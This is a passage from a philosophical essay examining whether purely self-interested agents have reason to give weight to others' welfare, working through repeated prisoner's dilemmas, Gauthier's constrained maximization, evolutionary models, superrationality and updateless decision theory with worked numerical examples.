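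T. M. Scanlon gives a psychological answer in *Contractualism and utilitarianism*. He thinks most people want to be able to justify their actions to others on grounds the others could not reasonably reject, and will make considerable sacrifices to avoid admitting that they can't. This desire could lead Anna to consider her choice from the stranger's point of view even though she knows who she is. Real people have this desire, but it is already a concern with other people's position, and neither self-interest nor consistency requires her to have it.

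This desire also doesn't lead directly to giving everyone's interests equal weight. The person left with nothing under policy A can complain that policy B would have given her 5 units. Under B, the other two can each complain only that they have 4 units fewer than under A. Someone who compares these complaints one at a time will choose B, although A produces 3 more units in total.

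## Why self-interested agents cooperate, and what weights result

The veil of ignorance makes Anna's selfish choice impartial by hiding from her who she is. An argument from self-interest alone has to work even when she knows who she is, and it can't assume that she wants to justify herself to anyone. It must show that she is better off taking other people into account. She might gain by cooperating with people she will meet again, by becoming someone others can trust, or by coming to care about people for their own sake. In each case we can work out how much weight she ends up giving to anyone else.

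### Repeated dealings

Game theorists study the problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Anna and her neighbour Ben each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets 3 units of welfare. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever Ben does, Anna gets more by defecting: 5 instead of 3 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. Ben is in the same position, so two egoists both defect and get 1 unit each, when they could have had 3.

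Strong enough concern for Ben would solve the problem. When Ben cooperates, Anna loses 2 units by cooperating and he gains 3, so she needs a welfare weight above 2/3. When he defects, she loses only 1 unit by cooperating and he gains 4, so a weight above 1/4 is enough. With a weight above 2/3, she therefore cooperates whatever he does.

An egoist, whose weight is 0, can behave the same way if she and Ben will keep meeting. Suppose Ben cooperates until Anna defects, and then defects forever. Let *d* be how much the next round counts compared with this one. *d* is lower if they may never meet again, or if Anna cares less about the future.

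- Cooperating in every round is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*).
- Defecting now is worth 5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, that is, when *d* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If there is always a 60% chance of another round, and Anna has no other reason to discount future rounds, she expects 7.5 units from cooperating and 6.5 from defecting. If the chance is only 40%, she expects 5 from cooperating and about 5.7 from defecting.

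The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* treats games of fixed length separately from games of indefinite length, and the difference matters to an egoist. If Anna and Ben know that round 100 is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it, so both will defect in round 100 whatever happens in round 99. They therefore have nothing to lose by defecting in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls this the "perverse unimportance of repetition".

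The argument weakens as defection becomes easier to hide. Suppose Ben discovers a defection only with probability *q*, because he may blame his loss on bad luck. Defecting once gains Anna 2 units now and risks losing 2 units in every later round, so she cooperates only if *q* is at least (1 − *d*)/*d*. If *d* is 0.8, a 25% chance of discovery is enough to deter her. If there is no chance of discovery, she defects however much she cares about the future.

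The argument also depends on how much Ben can hurt her. If his retaliation could only reduce her to 2 units a round instead of 1, *d* would have to be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or about 0.67. If he were too weak to bring her below 3, *d* would have to be 1, so an egoist who discounted the future at all would not cooperate with him, however often they dealt with each other.

Self-interest doesn't guarantee fair terms, even between equals. By the folk theorem of game theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play that leaves each of them better off than permanent defection would. Ben might announce that he will defect in every second round, and will defect forever if Anna objects. If she gives in, she averages about 1.5 units a round and he averages about 4. She would still prefer this to the 1 unit a round she would get from permanent defection, as long as *d*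 is at least about 0.85.

### Gauthier's conditional cooperator

Repetition can't give two people a reason to cooperate if they will meet only once. In his Stanford lectures, *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) argued that an egoist has a reason to cooperate even in a single meeting. He developed the theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He had earlier held the opposite view, writing in 1967 that someone who needs a non-moral reason for being moral can't have one.

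Gauthier began with the egoist's best defence. When two egoists end up with 1 unit each, each can blame the other's choice, because cooperating alone would have brought 0. He illustrated the problem with ten people who can each pay $5 to provide a benefit worth $1 to every one of the ten. If all of them pay, each gains $5, but anyone who doesn't pay ends up $4 better off than if they had, whatever the others do. Hobbes's solution was a ruler who punishes those who don't cooperate. Punishment changes the payoffs without making people any less egoistic, but enforcing it is expensive.

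Gauthier replied that an egoist makes the best of every situation she is in, but the way she chooses affects which situations she gets into. His argument has five steps.

1. A conditional cooperator cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, and defects against everyone else.
2. People can often tell what others are disposed to do.
3. Conditional cooperators will therefore cooperate with her, but not with an egoist.
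4. She gets 3 units from them, while an egoist gets 1. When she meets an egoist and recognizes him, she defects and gets 1, just as another egoist would.
5. An egoist who could choose her own disposition would therefore choose to become a conditional cooperator.

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier called such a person a constrained maximizer. He stressed that the argument applies even to someone who will face a prisoner's dilemma only once in her life, so she isn't cooperating to protect her reputation. When she meets another cooperator, she gives up the 2 extra units she could have gained by defecting. He described the choice to become a cooperator as "the egoist's last act as an egoist".

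The disposition pays only if people are good enough at recognizing it. Let *r* be the proportion of cooperators in the population. Suppose that two cooperators who meet recognize each other with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. Suppose also that a cooperator who meets an egoist mistakes him for a cooperator with probability *q*. In that case she gets 0 and he gets 5. The expected payoffs are:

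- cooperator: 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- egoist: 1 + 4*rq*

The cooperator does better when

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*)

| Proportion of cooperators | How many times larger *p* must be than *q* |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 6.5 |
| 1% | 51.5 |

For example, if half the population are cooperators, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a cooperator expects 1.7 units and an egoist 1.4. If *q* rises to 0.4, the cooperator expects 1.6 and the egoist 1.8. Gauthier accepted that whether cooperators do better is an empirical matter. He expected cooperators to get better at recognizing one another because they have so much to gain from it, though egoists also gain by getting better at disguise.

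In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) refined the calculation by allowing for accidental exploitation. He objected that the argument works only for a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The formula treats *r* as fixed, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, *r* depends on what they choose. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, cooperators do better only when they make up more than 20% of the population. Below that level, an egoist has good reason to remain one, and a population entirely of egoists will stay that way.

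### What each side brings to the bargain

The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious way to cooperate, but most real cooperation can take many forms, and some suit Anna better than others. Gauthier thought moral principles are the terms that fully rational people would agree on if they bargained before any society existed. These bargainers know their own talents and interests, unlike the people behind Rawls's veil. In *Morals by Agreement*, a person's concession is the fraction she gives up of the most she could hope to gain from cooperating. Gauthier's rule is to choose the terms that make the largest concession as small as possible. In simple cases with two people, both give up the same fraction.

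Suppose that Anna and Ben can each work alone, or work together and divide the product however they like.

| Anna alone | Ben alone | Together | Anna gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 10 | 100 | 65 | 35 |
| 40 | 0 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

In the last row Ben adds nothing, so Anna has no reason to bargain with him. He gets nothing, whatever his needs, because the calculation doesn't include them.

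We can't infer Ben's welfare weight from these cases, because someone who weighs everyone equally doesn't mind how a fixed total is divided. Suppose instead that cooperation could bring Anna up to 10 units or Ben up to 20, and that every unit Anna gives up brings Ben 2. Under Gauthier's rule, each gets half of their greatest possible gain, which is 5 units for Anna and 10 for Ben. Someone who weighed them equally would give Ben all 20, since that produces the largest total. Only someone who gave Ben a weight of exactly 0.5 would be content with the bargain. Anyone who gave him a higher weight would want him to get more, and anyone who gave him a lower weight would want him to get less. In cases like this one, Ben's weight is Anna's greatest possible gain divided by his, so it equals 1 only when each could gain the same amount.

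Gauthier tried to keep unfair advantages out of the bargain by allowing people to bring only their natural assets, not what their society has given them. But the bargain is imaginary. If the real Anna has inherited a lot of land, an egoist will ask why she should accept the terms she would have reached without it. In *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, Messina and Wiens (2020) say that theories of this type generally have difficulty finding principles that are both morally compelling and the only rational choice. They raise this objection against Michael Moehler's *Minimal Morality*, which limits the contract to deep and persistent moral disagreements and argues that a restricted version of Kant's categorical imperative is the uniquely rational way to settle them.

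### Pretending, and acting against one's interest

If Anna gains because others believe she will cooperate, she might do even better by pretending. Gauthier answered that other people may be too good at detecting pretence, or that the strain of keeping it up may be too great, but he didn't claim that this is always so. Suppose again that half the population are cooperators, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, so that a real cooperator expects 1.7 units. Anna does better by pretending if she can fool more than 35% of the cooperators she meets. By this argument, whether she has reason to become honest depends on how well she can pretend.

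The other main objection grants that the disposition is worth having. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sets out Gauthier's argument in two steps: it is rational to acquire the disposition because it brings the highest utility one can get in practice, and once one has it, it is rational to act on it. The second step doesn't obviously follow from the first. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a man who is attacked at home by a robber threatening to kill his children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational, so that threats no longer affect him and the robber has nothing to gain by making them. It was rational for him to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

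Suppose Ben has already cooperated, and Anna can now defect without any further consequence. Gauthier would say that defecting is no longer rational for her, because people disposed to defect don't get such opportunities. An egoist will say that she already has the opportunity, and that defecting now brings her 5 units instead of 3. If Anna has truly become a cooperator she won't defect, but this is a prediction about her behaviour and doesn't show that rational egoism recommends it. In a 2013 essay looking back on the book, Gauthier himself set constrained maximization aside. (Agents whose choices are correlated may have a different reason to cooperate, which doesn't depend on one of them detecting the other's disposition beforehand.)

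A constrained maximizer also need not care about anyone. She may keep her agreement with Ben while giving his welfare a weight of 0, and she has no agreement with the stranger who would gain 10 units but can offer her nothing in return.

### Self-interested reasons to care

Parfit argued that rational egoism can imply that people should stop being purely self-interested. One of his examples is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. She works so hard that she is often exhausted and depressed, and she would be happier if she worked a little less. But she could bring herself to work less only if she cared less about her books, and then her work would bore her, which would be worse for her. Under egoism, Kate should therefore keep her strong desire, even though it sometimes leads her to act against her own interests.

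Parfit denied that this refutes egoism, because under egoism people should have whatever motives will make their lives go best. But Kate's overwork is still irrational under the theory. If Anna came to care about strangers in the same way, and gave up 3 units for one of them, an egoist could approve of her becoming generous and still regard the gift as a mistake.

Schmidtz is more willing to call such acts rational. He has already argued that people have reason to acquire final concern because it gives them more to live for. He also argues for respecting limits on how we treat others. People want to be liked, but they also want to deserve it, and a successful liar can't have the honest relationships that make belonging to a community worthwhile. Anyone who notices that she has no principles may also find it harder to care what happens to her. Schmidtz thinks people maintain their self-regard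 partly by having a character worth caring about.

Unlike the argument from repeated dealings, this argument applies when nobody is watching, because Anna knows what she did even if the stranger never finds out. But it doesn't clearly require her to give, since she tells no lies and breaks no promise by keeping her own 3 units. It provides a reason to give only if she thinks a decent person would, and many decent people assign strangers a weight well below 1.

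Schmidtz also considers whether the argument could justify a soldier who falls on a grenade to save his comrades. He follows Gregory Kavka, who pointed out that accepting a risk of death can be rational even when accepting certain death would not be. Suppose that caring deeply about her friends makes Anna's life better by 20 units, but creates a 5% chance that she will make a sacrifice that leaves her 100 units worse off. The expected loss is 5 units, so the concern is worth acquiring. If the emergency comes, she loses 100 units, but by then she cares about her friends, and abandoning them would go against her own values.

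The same arithmetic limits how much concern is worth having. Suppose that raising Anna's weight for strangers from 0 to 0.3 would add 5 units to her welfare by enriching her life and subtract 2 through the gifts she would then make. Raising it from 0.3 to 1 would add only 1 more unit and subtract another 6. She should then stop at 0.3. The numbers are invented, but nothing about human psychology suggests that the best stopping point is exactly 1, or the same for everyone. Schmidtz also notes that some of the other things people live for are evil, since people go to war to have something to live for.

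Anna can't simply decide to have a weight of 0.3. She has to form it by habit, and habits don't respond to exact calculations. (A machine that could rewrite its own utility function would not face this obstacle.)

### Concern that evolves

Natural selection may already have given us some concern for one another. Evolutionary models can show how such concern arises, but success in these models means leaving descendants, which isn't the same as having a good life. Schmidtz makes the related point that explaining what causes us to care is no substitute for explaining why caring is rational. The models do still show which weights on others' interests survive competition with pure selfishness.

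The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull published an influential model in *Homo Moralis* (2013). They considered people who can't see each other's preferences, and found that selection favours those who maximize

utility = (1 − *k*) × payoff(*x*, *y*) + *k* × payoff(*x*, *x*)

where *x* is what I do and *y* is what the other person does. The first payoff is what I actually get. The second is what I would get if the other person did the same as I do. When *k* is 0, I am an ordinary egoist. When *k* is 1, I do whatever would be best for me if everyone did it, which resembles Kant's test of asking whether one could will a maxim as a universal law.

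The value of *k* depends on who meets whom. Alger and Weibull found that it evolves to equal the "index of assortativity", which measures how much more likely people with a rare type of preference are than everyone else to meet someone of that type. If people meet at random, the index is 0. For siblings who each inherit their preferences from a randomly chosen parent, it is 0.5. *k* evolves to this value because someone of a rare type meets her own type in a fraction *k* of her encounters, and in those encounters the other person actually does what she does. The formula therefore gives the average payoff that a newcomer playing *x* would receive. People who already maximize it are doing as well as any newcomer could, so no other type can displace them.

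In the prisoner's dilemma, someone facing a cooperator gets a utility of 3 from cooperating and 5 − 4*k* from defecting, so she cooperates when *k* is above 0.5. (The inequality is the same as the one for repeated dealings, with *k* in place of *d*.)

To apply the formula to Anna's gift, we must suppose that chance decided which of the two people could give. If Anna follows a rule of giving, she loses 3 units when she is the giver. She gains 10 when she is the recipient and the other person follows the same rule, and she counts this benefit at a fraction *k*. She therefore gives when 10*k* exceeds 3. In this case *k* works exactly like a welfare weight, and the result matches the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule for altruism between relatives. Siblings would make the gift if the recipient gained more than 6 units, but people who meet at random would never make it. Equal weight would require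 *k* to be 1, so a rare type would have to meet only its own kind.

In other situations, *k* and a welfare weight lead to different choices. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, discusses a puzzle from Douglas Hofstadter in which 20 people may each enter a draw, but someone wins the prize only if nobody else enters. An agent with *k* = 1 asks which policy would be best if everyone followed it, and enters with a probability of 1/20. If an agent who weighs everyone's welfare equally learns that nobody else has entered, she will certainly enter, since otherwise the prize is wasted. An agent with *k* = 1 who learns the same thing still enters with a probability of only 1/20, because what the others actually do makes no difference to her utility. Jon Elster, whom Istrate cites, regards this sort of reasoning as magical thinking, since people act as if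 their own choice could control everyone else's.

### Concern that others can see

Selection can also favour concern among people who meet at random, if they can see how altruistic others are. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) simulated 10,000 agents who each inherit a trait δ between 0 and 1. An agent values an outcome at (1 − δ) times its own payoff plus δ times the other's, so its welfare weight is δ/(1 − δ). An agent with δ = 0.5 weighs both payoffs equally, and one with a higher δ cares more about the other than about itself.

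All agents start with δ = 0. In each generation they pair up at random and play one game. Each knows the other's δ, and they play an equilibrium, meaning that neither could get an outcome it values more by changing only its own choice. They then reproduce according to their actual payoffs, regardless of how they value the outcome. About one offspring in a thousand gets a new random δ.

Salahshour and Couzin varied the reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and kept the other payoffs at 5, 1 and 0. Cooperation evolved only when the reward was above 4, so it would not have evolved with the reward of 3 that Anna and Ben receive. When the reward was 4.5, the agents fell into three types.

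| δ | Welfare weight | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | below 0.11 | always defects |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.11 to 0.25 | cooperates with altruists, defects against the selfish |
| above 0.2 | above 0.25 | always cooperates |

Agents in the middle row make cooperation possible. They cooperate with a mutant whose δ is high enough but not with a selfish agent, so caring about others can benefit an agent even though each act of cooperation lowers its own payoff. These agents reward altruism because, given how much they care, matching the other's choice is their best response, not because anyone programmed them to.

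The population never settles. When defectors are rare, unconditional cooperators do slightly better than conditional ones, because conditional cooperators sometimes fail to cooperate with each other. As the unconditional cooperators spread, defectors exploit them and multiply. Conditional cooperators then do best, because they cooperate only with those who cooperate back, and the cycle repeats. Confining the agents to a grid, where they play only their neighbours, weakened the cycles but otherwise changed little.

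This process doesn't favour equal weight. At a reward of 4.5, every agent with δ above 0.2 cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, so selection can't favour a weight of 1 over a weight of 0.3 or 9.

Salahshour and Couzin found a more definite value in the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to dig, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. The population settles at the lowest δ that makes an agent always cooperate, since agents who care less get into damaging standoffs and agents who care more can be exploited. Suppose a driver gets 5 units if only the other digs, 4 if both dig, 1 if she digs alone and 0 if neither does. When the other driver is digging, joining in lowers her payoff by 1 unit and raises the other's by 3, so the evolved weight is about 1/3. It would reach 1 only if joining in lowered her payoff by as much as it raised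 the other's, and then two drivers digging would produce no more total welfare than one.

The model's main assumption is that agents can see each other's δ perfectly. Salahshour and Couzin think this is reasonable for small groups or where people have reputations, and they leave the effects of uncertainty to later work. Gauthier's argument needs a similar assumption, so both arguments are weaker where people are good at faking concern.

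### The four tests

The table applies the four tests to each route.

| Route | What it needs besides self-interest and rationality | Weight for others | Covers those who can offer nothing? | Holds in the secret one-off case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealings | Nothing | 0 | No | No |
| Constrained maximization | Dispositions that others can detect | 0, with shares set by bargaining position | No | Only if there is an agreement to keep |
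| Cultivated concern (Schmidtz) | Facts about human psychology | Above 0 for some people | If she comes to care about them | Yes, for the people she cares about |
| Evolved preferences (Alger and Weibull) | Natural selection in place of self-interest | *k*, in cases like Anna's gift | If chance could have reversed the roles | Yes, if *k* is high enough |

Only cultivated concern both starts from Anna's self-interest and gives her a reason to care about the stranger for his own sake. A self-interested argument for equal weight would have to show that caring that much would make Anna's life better. Schmidtz thinks that beyond some point, more concern would make it worse.

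Equal weight appears in a few special cases: when two bargainers have the same amount to gain, when *k* is 1, and when a second digger in a snowdrift game adds nothing to the total. In each case, the weight of 1 comes from a symmetry in the situation. If Ben could gain twice as much from the bargain as Anna, his weight would fall to 0.5, even though a unit of welfare would still be worth just as much to him.

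## Choices correlated with other agents' choices

Some decision theorists think an egoist like Anna can have reason to cooperate with other people even if she cannot affect what they do, now or later. They keep her aims selfish but change the account of how to pursue them, so that she also considers what she can infer from her own choice about the choices of people who think as she does.

### Superrationality

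Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a game he set up for twenty friends. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice counted against all nineteen others. The payoffs were the ones Anna and Ben faced, in dollars: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one defected. Everyone would earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. The friends could not consult each other, and their only aim was to make as much money for themselves as possible. Hofstadter thought they should have reasoned like this:

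1. We are all rational, we face the same situation, and we all know this.
2. If reasoning settles what to do, it gives everyone the same answer, just as everyone who divides 507 by 13 correctly gets 39.
3. So either we will all cooperate or we will all defect.
4. I earn more if we all cooperate.
5. So I should cooperate.

Hofstadter called people who reason this way, and who count on each other to do so, superrational. The argument resembles the magical thinking Elster criticized, but Hofstadter denied that one player's choice causes anyone else's. Suppose a student calculates that 507 divided by 13 is 49, then corrects her answer to 39. She will also change her mind about what the other students wrote, though nothing on their papers has changed.

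Fourteen of the friends defected and earned $43 each. The six who cooperated earned $15.

The last step is the weak one. An orthodox game theorist can accept that rational players will all choose alike and still conclude that they will all defect and earn less than if they had all cooperated. To reach cooperation, each player must follow evidential decision theory, which means treating her own choice as evidence of what the others will do and picking the act with the highest expected earnings for her given that evidence.

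Suppose Anna thinks that Ben will choose as she does with probability *s*, whichever way she chooses.

- Cooperating is worth 3*s*.
- Defecting is worth 5(1 − *s*) + *s* = 5 − 4*s*.

She cooperates if *s* is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. If Ben is an exact copy of her in the same situation, *s* is 1, and she is choosing between 3 units and 1. If his choice is equally likely to match hers or differ from it, she expects 1.5 units from cooperating and 3 from defecting.

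Two players picked at random from among Hofstadter's friends would have made the same choice only about 56% of the time. This suggests that clever people are far from being copies of each other, though the figure isn't decisive, because what matters is how likely a match looks before anyone has chosen.

Similarity can also work against cooperation. Hofstadter describes a game that his friend Bob Wolf invented, in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. A player who feels slightly tempted to push will suspect that the others feel the same, which gives her a better reason to push, and the others can reason the same way. If each of the other nineteen has a 12% chance of pushing, holding back is worth only about $88 on average, less than the $100 for pushing.

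### Why causal decision theory still defects

According to causal decision theory, an agent should judge an act by its effects and treat whatever she can't affect as fixed. Anna's choice doesn't affect Ben's, and defecting is better for her whatever he does, so on this theory she should defect, even if Ben is her exact copy.

Oesterheld admits in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) that no experiment could settle the dispute between causal and evidential theorists. If Anna cooperates with her copy and gets 3 units, a causal theorist will say that she would have got 5 by defecting, and an evidential theorist that she would have got 1. We can't check who is right, because we see only the result of the choice she made. Philosophers are also divided on Newcomb's problem, a similar puzzle involving a predictor. In a survey Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional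 philosophers favoured the causal answer and about 20% the evidential one.

Even a causal decision theorist would sometimes want to become a cooperator. If Anna learns that a machine will copy her tonight and that she will play against the copies tomorrow, committing today to cooperate will cause all of them to cooperate. But this gives her no reason to cooperate with people who already exist.

Some evidence suggests that people reason evidentially without realizing it. Oesterheld cites experiments on the prisoner's dilemma by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. When players knew that the other person had defected, 97% of them defected, and when they knew the other person had cooperated, 84% did. When they didn't know, only 63% defected. Causal decision theory recommends defecting in all three cases. An evidential reasoner has more reason to cooperate when she doesn't know what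 the other player chose, because her own choice is then evidence about it. But the usual explanation is that the players were irrational, and Oesterheld doubts that most people have strong intuitions of this kind in everyday life.

### Gifts that the recipient can't return

Suppose that Anna and Ben can each secretly give up 3 units so that the other gains *g*. If Anna gives, she loses 3 and expects *s* × *g* from Ben, where *s* is the probability that he makes the same choice as she does. If she keeps her units, she expects (1 − *s*) × *g*. On this reasoning, she gives when (2*s* − 1) × *g* is greater than 3, so she acts as if she gave Ben's welfare a weight of 2*s* − 1.

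| Chance that Ben chooses as Anna does | Ben's weight | Gain needed (Anna's cost is 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | above 3 |
| 80% | 0.6 | above 5 |
| 65% | 0.3 | above 10 |
| 50% | 0 | no gain is enough |

Anna is equally selfish in every row. Equal weight requires perfect correlation, just as it required *k* to be 1 in Alger and Weibull's model.

The stranger has nothing to give, so his choices can't bring Anna anything. Gary Drescher argued in *Good and Real* (2006) that she may still have a selfish reason to help him. Oesterheld, who credits Drescher with the fullest earlier treatment of the idea, illustrates it with a long list of people who all think in similar ways. Each can either keep $5 or give $2 to each of at least three people further down the list. Nobody knows their own position. If Anna is on the list, only people above her can help her, and they face the same decision she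 does. If everyone gives, each person gives up $5 and receives, on average, about $6 or more.

This reasoning applies to secret gifts. Gauthier's cooperators had to detect each other, so a skilled impostor could do better than an honest person. Here Anna gains nothing by pretending to be generous, because her pretending would be evidence that people like her are pretending too.

Drescher thought that correlated choices could give egoists on Earth a reason to behave altruistically, and even be the basis of morality. Oesterheld thinks they rarely matter on Earth, because people usually know a lot about each other and can reward or punish what others do, and because anyone who takes evidential reasoning seriously is unlike most of the people she meets. He therefore applied the idea to civilizations so far apart that they can never interact. Suppose someone whose only goal is to reduce suffering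 lives in a world with little suffering left. She can advance her own goal by 1 unit, or advance the goals of distant agents who value art and discovery by 100. Somewhere else, an art lover in a world full of art and misery may face the opposite choice. If they reason alike, each has a reason to help the other's cause.

Weak correlations can be enough in this case. Many distant agents will share her goal of reducing suffering, and together they can do vastly more for it than she can alone. Even if her choice only slightly changes what she expects of each agent, the total may outweigh what she gives up. Researchers now call this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on it up to 2025, though the centre says the topic is not one of its current priorities.

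But an egoist can't take part, because nothing that happens in a distant galaxy makes her own life go better. Oesterheld requires participants to care about what happens in other parts of the universe. His argument can therefore persuade people who already have goals beyond themselves to serve other agents' goals too, but it can't derive such goals from self-interest.

### Who gets a share

Oesterheld argues that correlated agents should all maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions. If each favours her own goals even slightly, they will miss some gains. Each might take *x* for herself when she could have given the other slightly more than *x*, and both would end up with less than if they had both given.

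However, equal weights may not attract everyone. If a millionaire and a beggar with different goals give both sets of goals equal weight, the millionaire devotes half her resources to the beggar's goals and gets very little back. Oesterheld prefers weights that give every participant the same expected gain, and suggests adjusting the gains for the resources each contributes. As in Gauthier's bargain, a participant's share then depends on what she contributes. It may also depend on how similar her reasoning is to that of the other participants, because helping someone who reasons similarly is better evidence that others will help in return.

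Beings that don't reason superrationally, such as young children, animals and committed causal decision theorists, get no share. Anna loses nothing by excluding them, because doing so gives no superrational agent reason to expect to be excluded. Oesterheld says he cares about all three groups, but for other reasons.

The sum also includes whatever goals the participants have. He imagines twenty sadists who play a game like Hofstadter's in which the prize is hours of torturing a slave. If they reason alike, they should cooperate, and the result is more torture. The slaves make no choice in the game, so their welfare doesn't count.

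The participants also do not come to care about each other intrinsically. Oesterheld compares them to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic because it is dangerous not to.

### Learning too much

Cooperation along the list depends on nobody knowing their position. If the first person finds out she is first, she knows nobody can help her, so she keeps her $5. The second person could have received help only from the first, so he keeps his too, and so on down the list. The agreement among Scott Alexander's hundred men failed in the same way. In *Cooperation Un-Veiled*, Alexander hoped some superrational principle would rescue it but didn't know what the principle would be.

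Learning what others have chosen also weakens the reason to cooperate. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who is very good at predicting people tells each player in a game like Hofstadter's that nearly all the others will defect. Anna's choice then gives her almost no new evidence about what the others will do, so even evidential decision theory recommends defecting. Every player is told the same thing and defects, so the prediction comes true.

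The players could have prevented this by committing to cooperate before they met the postal worker. Updateless decision theory makes such commitments unnecessary, because an agent who follows it sticks to whichever policy looked best before she received her information, even when the information would now lead her to prefer something else.

The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks Anna for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin lands tails, Anna knows that she will never get the $10,000 and that paying just costs her $100, but an updateless agent still follows the policy and pays.

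The argument for paying is that people with this policy do better on average, and that anyone who could choose a policy before the toss would choose this one. The objection is that Anna is choosing after the toss. It may be rational to acquire a disposition but not to act on it, as with Parfit's man who took the drug.

Updateless choice also affects how agents share gains. Suppose two agents will each press one of two buttons tomorrow. One button sends a cake to the person pressing it, and the other sends 1.2 cakes to the other agent. The cakes will be all strawberry or all vanilla, with equal probability. The first agent values a strawberry cake at 2 units and a vanilla cake at 1, and the second has the opposite tastes. If each always sends cake to herself, each expects 1.5 units. If they always send everything to whoever prefers the flavour, that agent gets 2.2 cakes, worth 4.4 units, and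 the other gets none. Each therefore expects 2.2 units before learning the flavour. If the cakes are vanilla, the strawberry lover would do better to send a cake to herself, but an updateless agent keeps to the plan.

### From the mugger to the stranger

Alexander suggests in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) that counterfactual mugging comes close to Rawls's veil of ignorance. He imagines a poor person telling a rich one that, before God decided which of them would be rich, he had resolved to give charity if he became rich, provided he predicted that the other would have done the same for him. Someone who pays the mugger might then give to the poor person too. Alexander admits that he passes over whether the poor person can really predict what the rich one would do, and whether he made the resolution before he knew he was poor.

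In a half-joking piece published on April Fools' Day, Alexander extends the idea to superintelligent AIs that merge their values. If one AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war against another, they might agree to a 60–40 mixture of their goals. But if they reason updatelessly, they might give weaker parties more weight, since each could have been the weaker one. Alexander thinks they would end up maximizing the total utility of everyone willing to join. An AI certain that it was always going to be the strongest would have no selfish reason to accept those terms.

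The two questions that Alexander passes over matter a great deal for Anna. The mugger has resolved to pay according to her policy, but the stranger has made no such resolution. Suppose that she and the stranger might have had each other's roles. With the roles reversed, her policy of giving would have gained her 10 units only if he could predict and respond to it, or if he reasons so much like her that he would have given too. If he would have kept his units whatever her policy was, her policy loses her 3 units in her actual role and gains her nothing in the other. An updateless egoist would then keep her units. She would also keep them if the recipient were a baby or a dog, since neither could have made a similar choice in her place.

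A different version of the argument works even if the stranger chooses nothing. Anna's policy determines only what the person in her position does, but she evaluates it as if she might turn out to be either person. If the chances are equal, giving has the higher expected value, as it did for Harsanyi's observer. This version covers babies and animals if she counts herself as having had some chance of being one. It also gives an answer to the objection that she already knows who she is, because an updateless agent doesn't let that knowledge change her policy. It relies on two further assumptions.

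The argument needs a prior probability of being each person. In counterfactual mugging, the probabilities come from a coin, and there was a time before it landed. But there was never a time when Anna existed and might have turned out to be the stranger. If she assigns the two possibilities equal probabilities, she gives the stranger equal weight, but updateless decision theory doesn't require those probabilities. It also doesn't specify how much knowledge she should set aside. If she still takes it for granted that she is human, animals get no weight.

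The other assumption is that Anna still cares about possibilities she has ruled out. When she gives, the stranger gains 10 units, but her selfish reason for giving is that she would have gained them if she had been the stranger, and she knows she isn't. An egoist who cares only about how her actual life goes can accept that giving was the best policy in ignorance and still keep her 3 units.

### Where selfish values come from

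This reply assumes that an agent can sensibly stop caring about possibilities as she rules them out. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, questions this in *Where do selfish values come from?* by asking how one could design a selfish agent, and describes three designs.

- The agent cares about its own perceptions, such as its own pleasure.
- The agent's values contain a fixed and detailed description of one individual, itself, and it cares about whoever fits that description.
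- The agent begins by caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

The first and third designs refuse to pay the mugger. An agent of the third kind, for example, refuses because once it sees tails, it stops caring about the version of itself that would have seen heads. Such agents would want to change themselves if they considered the choice in advance. In an example from the discussion of the post, an egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to choose the 2 units, but a copy that cares only about its own pleasure will take the 1.

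The second design avoids this conflict, but Dai points out that humans are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. We might have started out as one of the other kinds and then fixed our selfish values in place. Or we might decide that letting our values change with each observation was a mistake, and return to our earlier values. Someone of the third kind who returned to the values she had before her first observation would no longer be selfish.

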